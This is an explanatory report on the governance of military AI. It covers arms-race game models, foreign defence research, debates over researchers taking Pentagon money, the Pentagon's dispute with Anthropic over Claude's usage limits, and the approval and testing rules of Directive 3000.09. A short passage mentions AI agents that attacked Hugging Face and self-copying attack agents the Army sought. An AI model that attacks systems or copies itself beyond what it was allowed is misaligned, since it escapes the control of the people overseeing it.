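The 2024 paper accepts that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and nothing else could stop its weapons. A simple game shows how two countries can end up in a race even if neither is aggressive. Countries A and B each decide whether to build autonomous weapons, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented values for each outcome, first for A and then for B.

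| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is one model of an arms race. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to build a weapon, and a higher score is better. If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both build and get 1, although each would have had 3 if neither had built. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, applies the dilemma to a defence minister who must choose between limits on autonomous drones and rapid deployment.

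Inspection can change the result if it gives a country time to respond. Suppose both countries have agreed to refrain, and inspectors have a probability q of finding a secret programme early enough for the other country to build too. The cheat then gets 1 if the inspectors succeed and 4 if they fail:

expected value of cheating = 1 × q + 4 × (1 − q) = 4 − 3q

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is no longer the better choice once q is above one third. But a country that expects its rival to build will still build, because building then gives it 1 and refraining gives it 0. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which uses similar games to study a race for superintelligent AI, makes the same point, that inspection helps only when both countries would refrain if they were confident that the other would too.

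A shared fear of accidents changes the values in the table. Suppose any country that builds the weapons has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would lose it 15 points, an expected loss of 1.5. Building alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 each country gets if neither builds. Building when the rival also builds is worth −0.5, less than the 0 from refraining while the rival builds. Each country does better by refraining whatever the other does, so both refrain even without inspectors.

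But both sides have to share the fear. If only A believes in the danger, A refrains, B builds, and A gets 0. American officials have doubted that rivals would be as careful. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), of which Work was vice chair, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in 2021. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing these weapons responsibly and using them lawfully.

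Safer weapons could restart the race. If research halves the risk of an accident to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.75. Building alone is then worth 3.25, and building when the rival builds is worth 0.25, so both countries build and each ends up with 0.25 instead of 3. DARPA's work on reliability could have this effect, although it would also prevent accidents with weapons that countries would have built anyway.

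Early research can also shorten the time needed to build weapons, which gives inspectors less time to find a secret programme. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year. If the weapons take five years to build, the chance of finding the programme before they are finished is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, and cheating is not worth the risk. If earlier research has cut the building time to one year, the chance is only 20 per cent, and cheating is worth the risk. But the same research would help an honest country catch up with a cheat, which reduces what the cheat can gain. DARPA's research could therefore either weaken or strengthen an arms control agreement.

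Inspecting autonomous weapons would be difficult. A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference is in the software. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that a country may prefer an arms race to inspections that reveal its military secrets. In 2021 NSCAI judged that nobody could yet verify an agreement on AI weapons, and urged the government to develop ways to do so without exposing sensitive details.

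### What other countries publish

Without inspections, governments have to judge each other's research from spying, public displays and official documents. These documents vary greatly in how much they reveal.

The European Defence Fund has the clearest published limit. The EU set it up in 2021 with about €8 billion for seven years, roughly a third of it for research. Its founding regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people, but allows work on defences against such weapons. The European Commission publishes the fund's calls for proposals, the winning teams and the amounts awarded. But the regulation does not define meaningful human control, and participating governments can classify a project's results.

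Unlike DARPA, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory employs its own scientists, though it also pays companies and universities. It has publicised trials such as a 2021 test of a swarm of 20 drones. In 2023 it organised a trial in which British, American and Australian machines tracked military targets together and received new AI models in flight. The public accounts of these trials include little about how often the machines made mistakes. The defence ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

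Russia founded its Advanced Research Foundation in 2012, partly as an answer to DARPA. The foundation has publicised robots such as FEDOR, a humanoid that flew to the International Space Station in 2019, and Marker, an experimental ground vehicle. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, said that Markers would fight Western tanks in Ukraine, but no convincing evidence emerged that they had destroyed any. Russian publicity is a poor guide to what the machines can do. A different armed vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets during a 2018 test in Syria, according to The Indian Express.

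China is the hardest of the four to assess. Since 2016, the Central Military Commission, which commands its armed forces, has had a Science and Technology Commission to guide military research. It publishes nothing like DARPA's detailed budget, so outsiders rely on procurement notices, patents and academic papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and estimated spending of more than $1.6 billion a year. By 2026 some researchers thought China was spending about as much as the United States.

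The close ties between civilian and military research in China add to the uncertainty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 universities and 45 companies were working on uncrewed or autonomous underwater craft by 2021. Tianjin's city government promoted dozens of models as suitable for both civilian and military use, so the number of projects is a poor guide to how many weapons China is developing.

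The United States publishes more than China or Russia, but it too reveals more about its plans than about its results. DARPA has announced that it wants 100,000 agents to work together, but officials would not say whether its AI beat a human pilot in a real aircraft. The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggests that governments unsure about AI weapons may overestimate them because they fear investing too little. If so, DARPA could make rivals less anxious by publishing its failures as well as its ambitions, but that would also show them which weaknesses to attack.

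## Should researchers and companies take military money?

DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so its programmes depend on universities and companies that agree to take part. Some people refuse because they object to a particular weapon. Others object to any military funding, even for research with no obvious link to weapons. They argue that it changes what scientists choose to study and makes them partly responsible for what armies do with the results. There is good evidence that the Pentagon tries to steer university research, but much less about how far it succeeds.

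### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) is the most detailed study of the Pentagon's side of this relationship. Lucy Suchman had also criticized DARPA's Strategic Computing plan in 1984. The three researchers started with 46,175 US grant solicitations from a government website and kept only PDF files from the Pentagon, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a search engine for these documents and used other software to find calls that the Pentagon reissues regularly and to sort passages into 40 topics. Then they chose some of the calls to read closely. They meant the results to suggest lines of inquiry, not to measure everything the Pentagon funds.

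Widder and colleagues found that even the Pentagon's calls for basic research, which is supposed to be done without a particular product in mind, steer applicants towards military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, invites "blue sky" ideas but requires them to be "related to long-term national security needs". One of the fellowship's aims is to train students for the defence workforce. In a call to historically Black colleges and universities, the Army suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

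Anyone who wants military money has a reason to describe a general problem in military terms, but it is harder to tell how much this changes the research itself. A mathematician might add a paragraph about battlefields to her proposal and then do the work she had already planned, or she might drop a problem she preferred because she could not describe it in military terms.

Widder and colleagues also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem". The Pentagon praises a technique, names an obstacle to using it in realistic conditions and offers money to remove the obstacle, so every success becomes a reason for more research. In 2021 it praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that the method would work on practical problems.

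This pattern is weak evidence of anything peculiar to the military, because cancer researchers also justify new grants by pointing to what the last drug could not do. The Pentagon has also criticized AI as well as praised it. In 2018 it complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and some of its calls for proposals excluded it. Three years later it predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Widder and colleagues objected that it gave no evidence, but the forecast looks much more plausible now that Army Cyber Command runs AI agents on its networks.

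The third part of the study is about what DARPA imagines AI doing in battle. Widder and colleagues searched the agency's calls for "AI", found 101 documents from 2010 to 2023, and discussed some that mentioned the battlefield. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera for ground robots that could recognise actions and reason about them. If someone carried a box into a building and came out without it, the camera should infer that the box was still inside. If a boy walked up to a soldier with an object in his hands, it should predict that he would hand the object over, though Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot the boy.

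In a 2019 call connected with its Mosaic programme, DARPA sought ideas to give American forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". By 2020 it was asking for software that could estimate the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera without seeing the person's face. These calls are good evidence of what DARPA hopes for. But the researchers selected calls that mentioned fighting, so the calls cannot show what share of DARPA's AI research has such aims.

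Widder and colleagues also examined only the funding calls, not who won the money or what the winners produced. They suggest studying the contracts in future work. A call and its results can differ greatly, as they did for DARPA's autonomous land vehicle in the 1980s.

### Is basic research separate from its uses?

People who accept military money for basic research often say that a general method has no purpose of its own, so whoever applies it is responsible for the result. A*, the route-finding method that the Shakey team invented with DARPA's money, is a good test. For each place it could explore next, A* calculates

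f = g + h

where g is the cost of getting there and h is an estimate of the cost of the rest of the journey. It explores the place with the lowest f first. For a driver, the cost might be minutes. Suppose one junction is 10 minutes away and probably 20 minutes from the destination, while another is 15 minutes away and probably 10 from the destination. A* continues from the more distant junction, because 25 is less than 30.

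Engineers using A* can choose what counts as a cost. Navigation software for cars uses time or distance. Researchers have planned routes for military drones by assigning a high cost to places within range of enemy radar. The mathematics is the same, so the Shakey team could not have published a version that worked only for car navigation.

This supports the defence of basic research, but it also shows that the source of the money made little difference, since armies could have used A* just as easily if a civilian agency had paid for it. An astrophysicist interviewed in Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said that most scientists in the field would not work directly on war. But they are still "curiously complicit", because the military can take anything they publish.

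Even when a method has no specific application, its sponsor can have a purpose in funding it. University of Michigan STPP (2026), a science policy programme, criticised the university's partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It argued that security agencies have long funded research that seems unrelated to weapons because they expect to need it one day. Researchers can often find out why an army is funding their work, even though they may not know how it will use the results.

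### Researchers who refuse

In the late 1970s, Benjamin Kuipers was working on how a robot could build a map of its surroundings from its sensors alone. DARPA funded a year of this work after his doctorate. When he looked for more money, the only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, according to Mackenzie in *A Focus on Trust*. A robot that carries medicines around a hospital needs a similar map, but no hospital was offering to fund the research. Kuipers, who had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and had since joined the Quakers, decided never to take military money again.

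He refuses military money even for harmless projects, though he accepts that the armed forces fund some good research. He told Trinity News that his refusal is a testimony, and that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he took Pentagon money for medical robots but refused it for missiles, people would have to study his grants to learn where he stood. His argument depends on other people hearing about his refusal, not on the refusal stopping any weapon, so it still holds if someone else does the work.

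Kuipers moved to other problems in AI, had a long career at two universities and supervised 37 doctoral students. His case shows that a researcher can refuse military money and still have a successful career. But his story comes from a college magazine, which is less likely to feature researchers who refused and then ran out of money.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who sided with Parnas over missile defence, made a broader case in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper. He was born in Germany, and the behaviour of German academics under Hitler weighed on him. He was especially critical of colleagues' excuses, such as the claim that computer vision was only a tool that might heal people or guide missiles. Weizenbaum replied that its use might be uncertain in an imaginary society, but that in their own society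 the armed forces were obviously going to use it. Saying that someone else would do the work anyway, he added, could equally excuse murder.

Weizenbaum also rejected useful by-products as a reason to do military research. A colleague had suggested in print that Strategic Computing might lead to televisions that change channel on a spoken command. Weizenbaum compared this to asking doctors to work on germ warfare because the research might also produce antitoxins. He thought most doctors would refuse, and would work on antitoxins directly if they wanted them.

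Weizenbaum underestimated civilian uses. He said the great inventions of the previous 50 years served mainly military purposes, but computer vision is now used in phones and medical scanners as well as in drones. His point about doctors is stronger, though it assumes someone will pay for the direct route.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, argue that AI researchers are "implicated" in the harm that AI weapons do. They take the term from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to a harmful system and benefit from it without controlling it. They recommend funding research through civilian grants, charitable foundations and even crowdfunding. They acknowledge that a professor with a permanent post can refuse military money far more easily than a young researcher, and that foreign students take extra risks if they protest. This difficulty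 is serious because a student may depend on a grant that a professor decided to accept.

### Researchers who accept

Some researchers take military money because they can publish their findings, or because they expect civilians to benefit, as happened with the internet. Others think they have a duty to help defend their country. They can also argue that the armed forces will build AI systems anyway, and worse ones without expert help. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), from CNAS, a Washington research organisation, argued for such help after Google withdrew from a Pentagon project.

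Researchers who accept some military work and refuse the rest have to decide where to draw the line. *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, does not treat all collaboration with armed forces as a problem. It gives automatic landing, navigation and refuelling as less controversial examples, and asks universities to consider later uses. But Kuipers's sponsors wanted navigation for their missiles. A researcher who follows this advice would need to know which machine the navigation is for, and that may change after the grant ends.

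The choice can be awkward for critics too. Sireesh Gururaja, who wrote the solicitation study with two others, disclosed that military money partly supported his work, though not that project. He was then at Carnegie Mellon University, where such money is hard to avoid.

### Dependence at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to a 2023 university presentation cited by Widder and colleagues. Only two universities received more Pentagon money. To replace all of it, Carnegie Mellon would need to raise its other research income by 72 per cent. The 42 per cent is for the whole university, so some departments could refuse the money with little effect, while others might have to shrink.

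To protect academic freedom, the university requires by default that researchers be able to publish military-funded work. It allows restricted research in separate units and, by exception, in ordinary departments. Its School of Computer Science has debated the ethics of this funding and distinguished weapons research from other military research. The school did not class Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as weapons research because the university had not mounted weapons on it. By that standard, work on the RACER vehicles at Fort Knox would not count as weapons research either until someone armed them.

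Dependence on military money can affect people who never apply for a military grant. In a 1985 talk, Weizenbaum said that a student who wanted to work on something unrelated to Strategic Computing might find the money but not a supervisor, because the whole laboratory was busy with military projects. Critics of the University of Michigan similarly predict that researchers in scientific computing will align their work with what the security agencies want.

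The pressure on universities to take military money may grow. According to The Nation, universities moved much of their classified research to separate, off-campus centres after the Vietnam War, and the armed forces now want closer access to university experts in AI and robotics. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose between 2022 and 2023 from $269 million to $4.3 billion, which was 95 per cent of the federal total. The government can end up spending far less than the potential value, and much of the money goes to companies. But universities seeking federal money for AI have fewer alternatives if nearly all of it comes from one department.

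### Google and Project Maven

A company can refuse military money on a larger scale than a professor can. Project Maven, whose former chief engineer now directs DARPA, used AI to classify objects in video from military drones. CNAS describes it as the first deep-learning system the US military used in operations. When Google's part in it became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and outside researchers wrote another. Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* described the problem as dual use, since a company that wants to avoid harm cannot easily control what an army does with its software.

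On 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It let it run into 2019 and promised a set of ethical principles, according to Scientific American's *How Google Could Help End War*. The protest therefore changed the company's decision, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit it with slowing Google's move towards military work.

It did not stop Maven. The project became central to the business of Palantir, a military software company that won a $480 million Army contract for it in 2024. Some smaller companies also lost staff over military work. The ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019) explains why one employee resigned from the AI company Clarifai. But the Pentagon needed only one capable supplier. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is 0.8⁵, or about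 33 per cent.

In 2025 Google withdrew its commitment not to use AI for harmful purposes, and Pentagon contracts followed, according to Common Dreams. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes spending months trying to prevent a deal that would place no limits on using Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The employee asked many senior people to act, including some known for their concern about AI safety, but nearly all declined.

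### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike Google's protesters, the AI company Anthropic was willing to supply the armed forces with its model, Claude. But it wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Talks collapsed early in 2026, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic could lose sales to those contractors as well as to the Pentagon.

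Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the case for the designation in a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the company was therefore a risk to the supply chain, because the many weapons makers in it could not use its product. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two over which the talks failed. If he is right about the terms, the dispute affects a large part of the Pentagon's ordinary business, not only weapons that choose their own targets.

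Both sides have a reasonable argument. A military commander cannot plan around software that may not carry out a lawful order, and voters cannot remove a supplier the way they can remove a government. But companies routinely set conditions on what they sell, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without penalising Anthropic's other customers.

The courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations because they rest on different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that it went beyond the statute and that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its public criticism (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

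The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude and could change it to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter its version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic could in theory send updates. They did not question the company's motives, writing that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

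Both rulings remain in effect. In practice this favours the Pentagon, which needs only one valid designation to keep removing Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Other federal agencies can still use Claude under the Washington ruling. The Pentagon has not found it easy to do without the model, and used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks failed. By November, Michael said the department was no longer using it for "war activities".

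Anthropic's limits have so far constrained the Pentagon in much the same way as Google's withdrawal from Maven. They restrict what the armed forces can do with one company's product, but most of Anthropic's main competitors have signed agreements with the Pentagon. The designation is a consequence that Google did not face in 2018. A company that wants to avoid the same treatment might now drop its limits or decide not to sell to the Pentagon at all.

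Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

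## Which Pentagon rules apply, and do they reach research?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons twice, before formal development and again before forces use them. DARPA's research normally ends before the first approval. The directive's design standards and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI can apply to earlier work, but they are more general, and projects don't need a senior official's signature to show that they comply.

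### Is the 2023 version still in force?

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. The latest revision dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a yearly review of the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

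The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide, although the Pentagon may have changed its policy without announcing it. In April 2026 it quietly approved new doctrine on choosing targets, which became known when Bloomberg reviewed the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The president's order could lead to looser or stricter rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared the Pentagon would rewrite its policies too quickly, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 revision, was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s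 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions only needed updating.

### What the directive requires

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012. The original version referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), drops the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

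The directive requires designers to build weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Leaving it open is practical because a gun that shoots down missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that searches a town. But a vague standard also makes it hard to prove that a weapon breaks the rule.

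The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version, and it is also true of the 2023 version. A Pentagon official was wrong to tell NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop, because the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator.

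Under one of the more precise requirements, a weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Suppose a commander gives a drone 20 minutes to destroy a radar inside a square 5 km across. During those 20 minutes, the drone could attack even if jamming prevented it from contacting an operator. If it hasn't found the radar by then and still can't contact an operator, it has to break off.

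Developers also have to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, which was the problem in DARPA's 1983 radar story. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. The directive aims to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it gives no number for those levels.

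### Which weapons need approval

Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At this stage, they only need to see plans for testing.

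A second approval comes before fielding, when forces receive the weapon for real operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary for this review, and the three officials look at test results instead of plans. They also check that operators are properly trained, that someone will monitor the weapon for problems, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

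Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, also oversees DARPA. He may therefore have to judge a weapon that grew out of research he oversaw, although the other two officials would still have to agree.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need these approvals. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they shoot only at equipment. A warship's automatic gun normally qualifies. Supervised weapons can also defend crewless ships and vehicles without senior approval. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

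The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is broader than it sounds. An operator can select a group of targets, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", the directive's own example. The weapon can then track the aircraft and determine which to attack first and when to fire. A commander who sent AI-controlled jets against four particular fighters might therefore be using semi-autonomous weapons. If the commander instead ordered them to attack any enemy fighter in the area, the same jets would be autonomous weapons and would need senior approval.

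The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber weapons. The gap for cyber weapons looks more serious after 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on cybersecurity problems. The self-copying agents that the Army wanted for attacks on enemy networks would not need approval under the directive, though other laws and policies cover military hacking.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the approving officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive both reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

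### Where DARPA's research falls

The first approval is tied to the start of formal development. For the largest weapons programmes, that start is Milestone B, the decision to engineer a weapon for production. For others, it comes after a review of the preliminary design, once engineers have dealt with the main technical risks. Work after Milestone B normally belongs to budget stage 6.5, and DARPA's research money ends at 6.3. A project can therefore leave DARPA and go through all of stage 6.4 before anyone has to submit it for senior approval.

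The rest of the directive covers the design and testing of autonomous weapons and applies to all defence agencies, including DARPA. Their directors may consider supporting a weapon only if it is feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards. If DARPA paid for a prototype missile that could choose its own targets, these standards would apply from the start.

However, much of DARPA's research on autonomy does not involve weapons as the directive defines them. A RACER vehicle without a gun is an unarmed platform, and DICE is software in a simulation. If a military service later used DICE's methods to coordinate armed drones, the directive would require testers to look for unexpected group behaviour, but DARPA would have finished its own tests by then.

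There is good reason to wait until formal development before reviewing a weapon. Senior officials have to judge its targets, area of operation and risk to civilians, and nobody can do that for a program that has only fought simulated aircraft. An earlier review might also stop research that turns out to be useful for navigation or rescue. But by the time formal development begins, engineers have made many of the main design choices and a military service has decided that it wants the weapon. Adding a reliable way to stop it could then be slow and expensive. Programme managers could address this simply by including some of the directive's requirements, such as limits on time and area, in their own research goals.

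Under the directive, any operational use of a weapon counts as fielding, so a commander cannot avoid the second approval by calling the weapon a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

### One air-combat agent, from simulation to service

Suppose the Air Force adopts an agent from DARPA's AIR programme to fly an uncrewed fighter that chooses its own targets. The table shows when each check would first apply.

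| Stage | What happens | Checks that first apply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing teams | DARPA reviews proposals | DARPA's security checks |
| Simulation | The agent learns to fight virtual aircraft | The 2020 ethical principles for AI |
| Flights with simulated weapons | The agent flies an F-16 with a safety pilot on board | Flight safety approval |
| Design of an armed version | Engineers connect the agent to real weapons | The directive's design and testing standards |
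| Start of formal development | The Air Force decides to build the fighter | Preliminary legal review and first senior approval |
| Operational testing | Crews try it in realistic conditions | Assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, if it oversees the programme |
| Fielding | Squadrons receive it for operations | Full legal review and second senior approval |
| Updates | Engineers retrain the agent | New safety tests, and new senior approvals if the changes are substantial |

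DARPA's air-combat agents have reached the third stage. The Pentagon could decide that the design standards already apply to them because they are meant for combat, but the directive is unclear about when a research program becomes part of a weapon. If the Air Force chose to have an operator select each group of enemy aircraft, it could skip both senior approvals.

Updates will probably cause the most difficulty. The engineers who put AI in the X-62A retrained it daily. Under the directive, an approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials reviewed. A retrained agent might fly almost exactly as before but react differently to one unusual radar signal. The directive has no test for whether that difference is substantial.

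### Legal review

Pentagon lawyers review new weapons to check that they comply with American and international law, especially the law of war. The Pentagon has required these reviews since 1974. A 1977 treaty also obliges its members to carry them out, but the United States never ratified it. Semi-autonomous weapons need a legal review even though many of them don't need senior approval.

A weapon that learns is harder to review than a new type of bullet. A lawyer can read the design and the intended use, but testers have to determine whether the weapon can distinguish a tank from a bus. The first review is preliminary because most of the test results do not exist yet.

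Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up some of these reviews. It calls for lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, and officials can grant temporary approval when tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable. The legal questions are easier for these weapons because their targets are drones. The memo does not apply to other weapons, and 10 days would be very little time to review an agent that attacks crewed vehicles.

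### The testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons. The office approves test plans and judges whether the results give enough confidence in a system. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

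Autonomous weapons need more testing than most other weapons. If each mission has the same independent chance p of a serious failure, the chance of completing n missions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that failures occur in fewer than one mission in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive missions without one. The X-62A's AI made 21 test flights while engineers were rewriting its software. Even if the software had stayed the same and all 21 flights had gone without a serious failure, they would rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates above about 13 per cent.

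The directive encourages simulation, which can provide thousands more trials, but the results depend on how well the simulator represents the enemy. The directive also requires new tests after software changes, to check that important safety features still work. A smaller testing office will find it harder to keep up with weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

### The ethical principles of 2020

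The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They require people to remain responsible for AI systems and work to reduce unintended bias. People must also understand how the systems work, test them for clearly defined uses, and be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles cover development as well as use, so they apply to DARPA's research long before senior officials review a weapon.

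A 2021 memo turned the principles into six broad priorities, and a 2022 plan divided these into 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined progress in October 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the tasks were still incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

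The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not match the six priorities, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February. But monitoring is one of the few ways to detect a change in a system's behavior after testing ends.

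Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the priorities come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. They carry more weight for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles and the 2022 plan. Senior officials therefore have to check weapons against the 2022 plan, which the Pentagon has not finished carrying out.

The AI office that leads this work has also lost some of its independence. It used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The move could help researchers apply the principles earlier. But Michael, the under secretary, is now in charge of both DARPA and the office that promotes responsible AI. He is also one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons for development.

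### DARPA's advisers and security checks

DARPA brings in outside scholars to advise on the ethical, legal and social effects of its research. Rebecca Crootof has done this as a visiting scholar, and the ASIMOV programme has its own advisory group. Advisers can influence a project while it is still easy to change, but Directive 3000.09 does not require DARPA to publish their advice. It also gives them no power to stop a project, so a manager who disagrees with them could continue it.

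DARPA's security checks on fundamental research are meant to reduce the risk that a rival will get the results. The agency looks at the foreign ties and funding of the senior people on a proposal. A team could pass these checks without anyone considering whether its work would lead to a safe or lawful weapon.

### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, called for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. It set new deadlines for developing AI and required the department to measure how much new systems help with military missions. The Pentagon had used "responsible AI" to refer to its work on safety and trust. According to GAO, the strategy added that responsible AI means using models without company restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over this issue.

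The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, so a weapons developer has to follow both. The two do not always conflict. The 2022 plan also aimed to speed up the use of AI, on the theory that soldiers will use a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. But a manager with a deadline has a reason to cut testing, especially when the offices that would object are short of staff.

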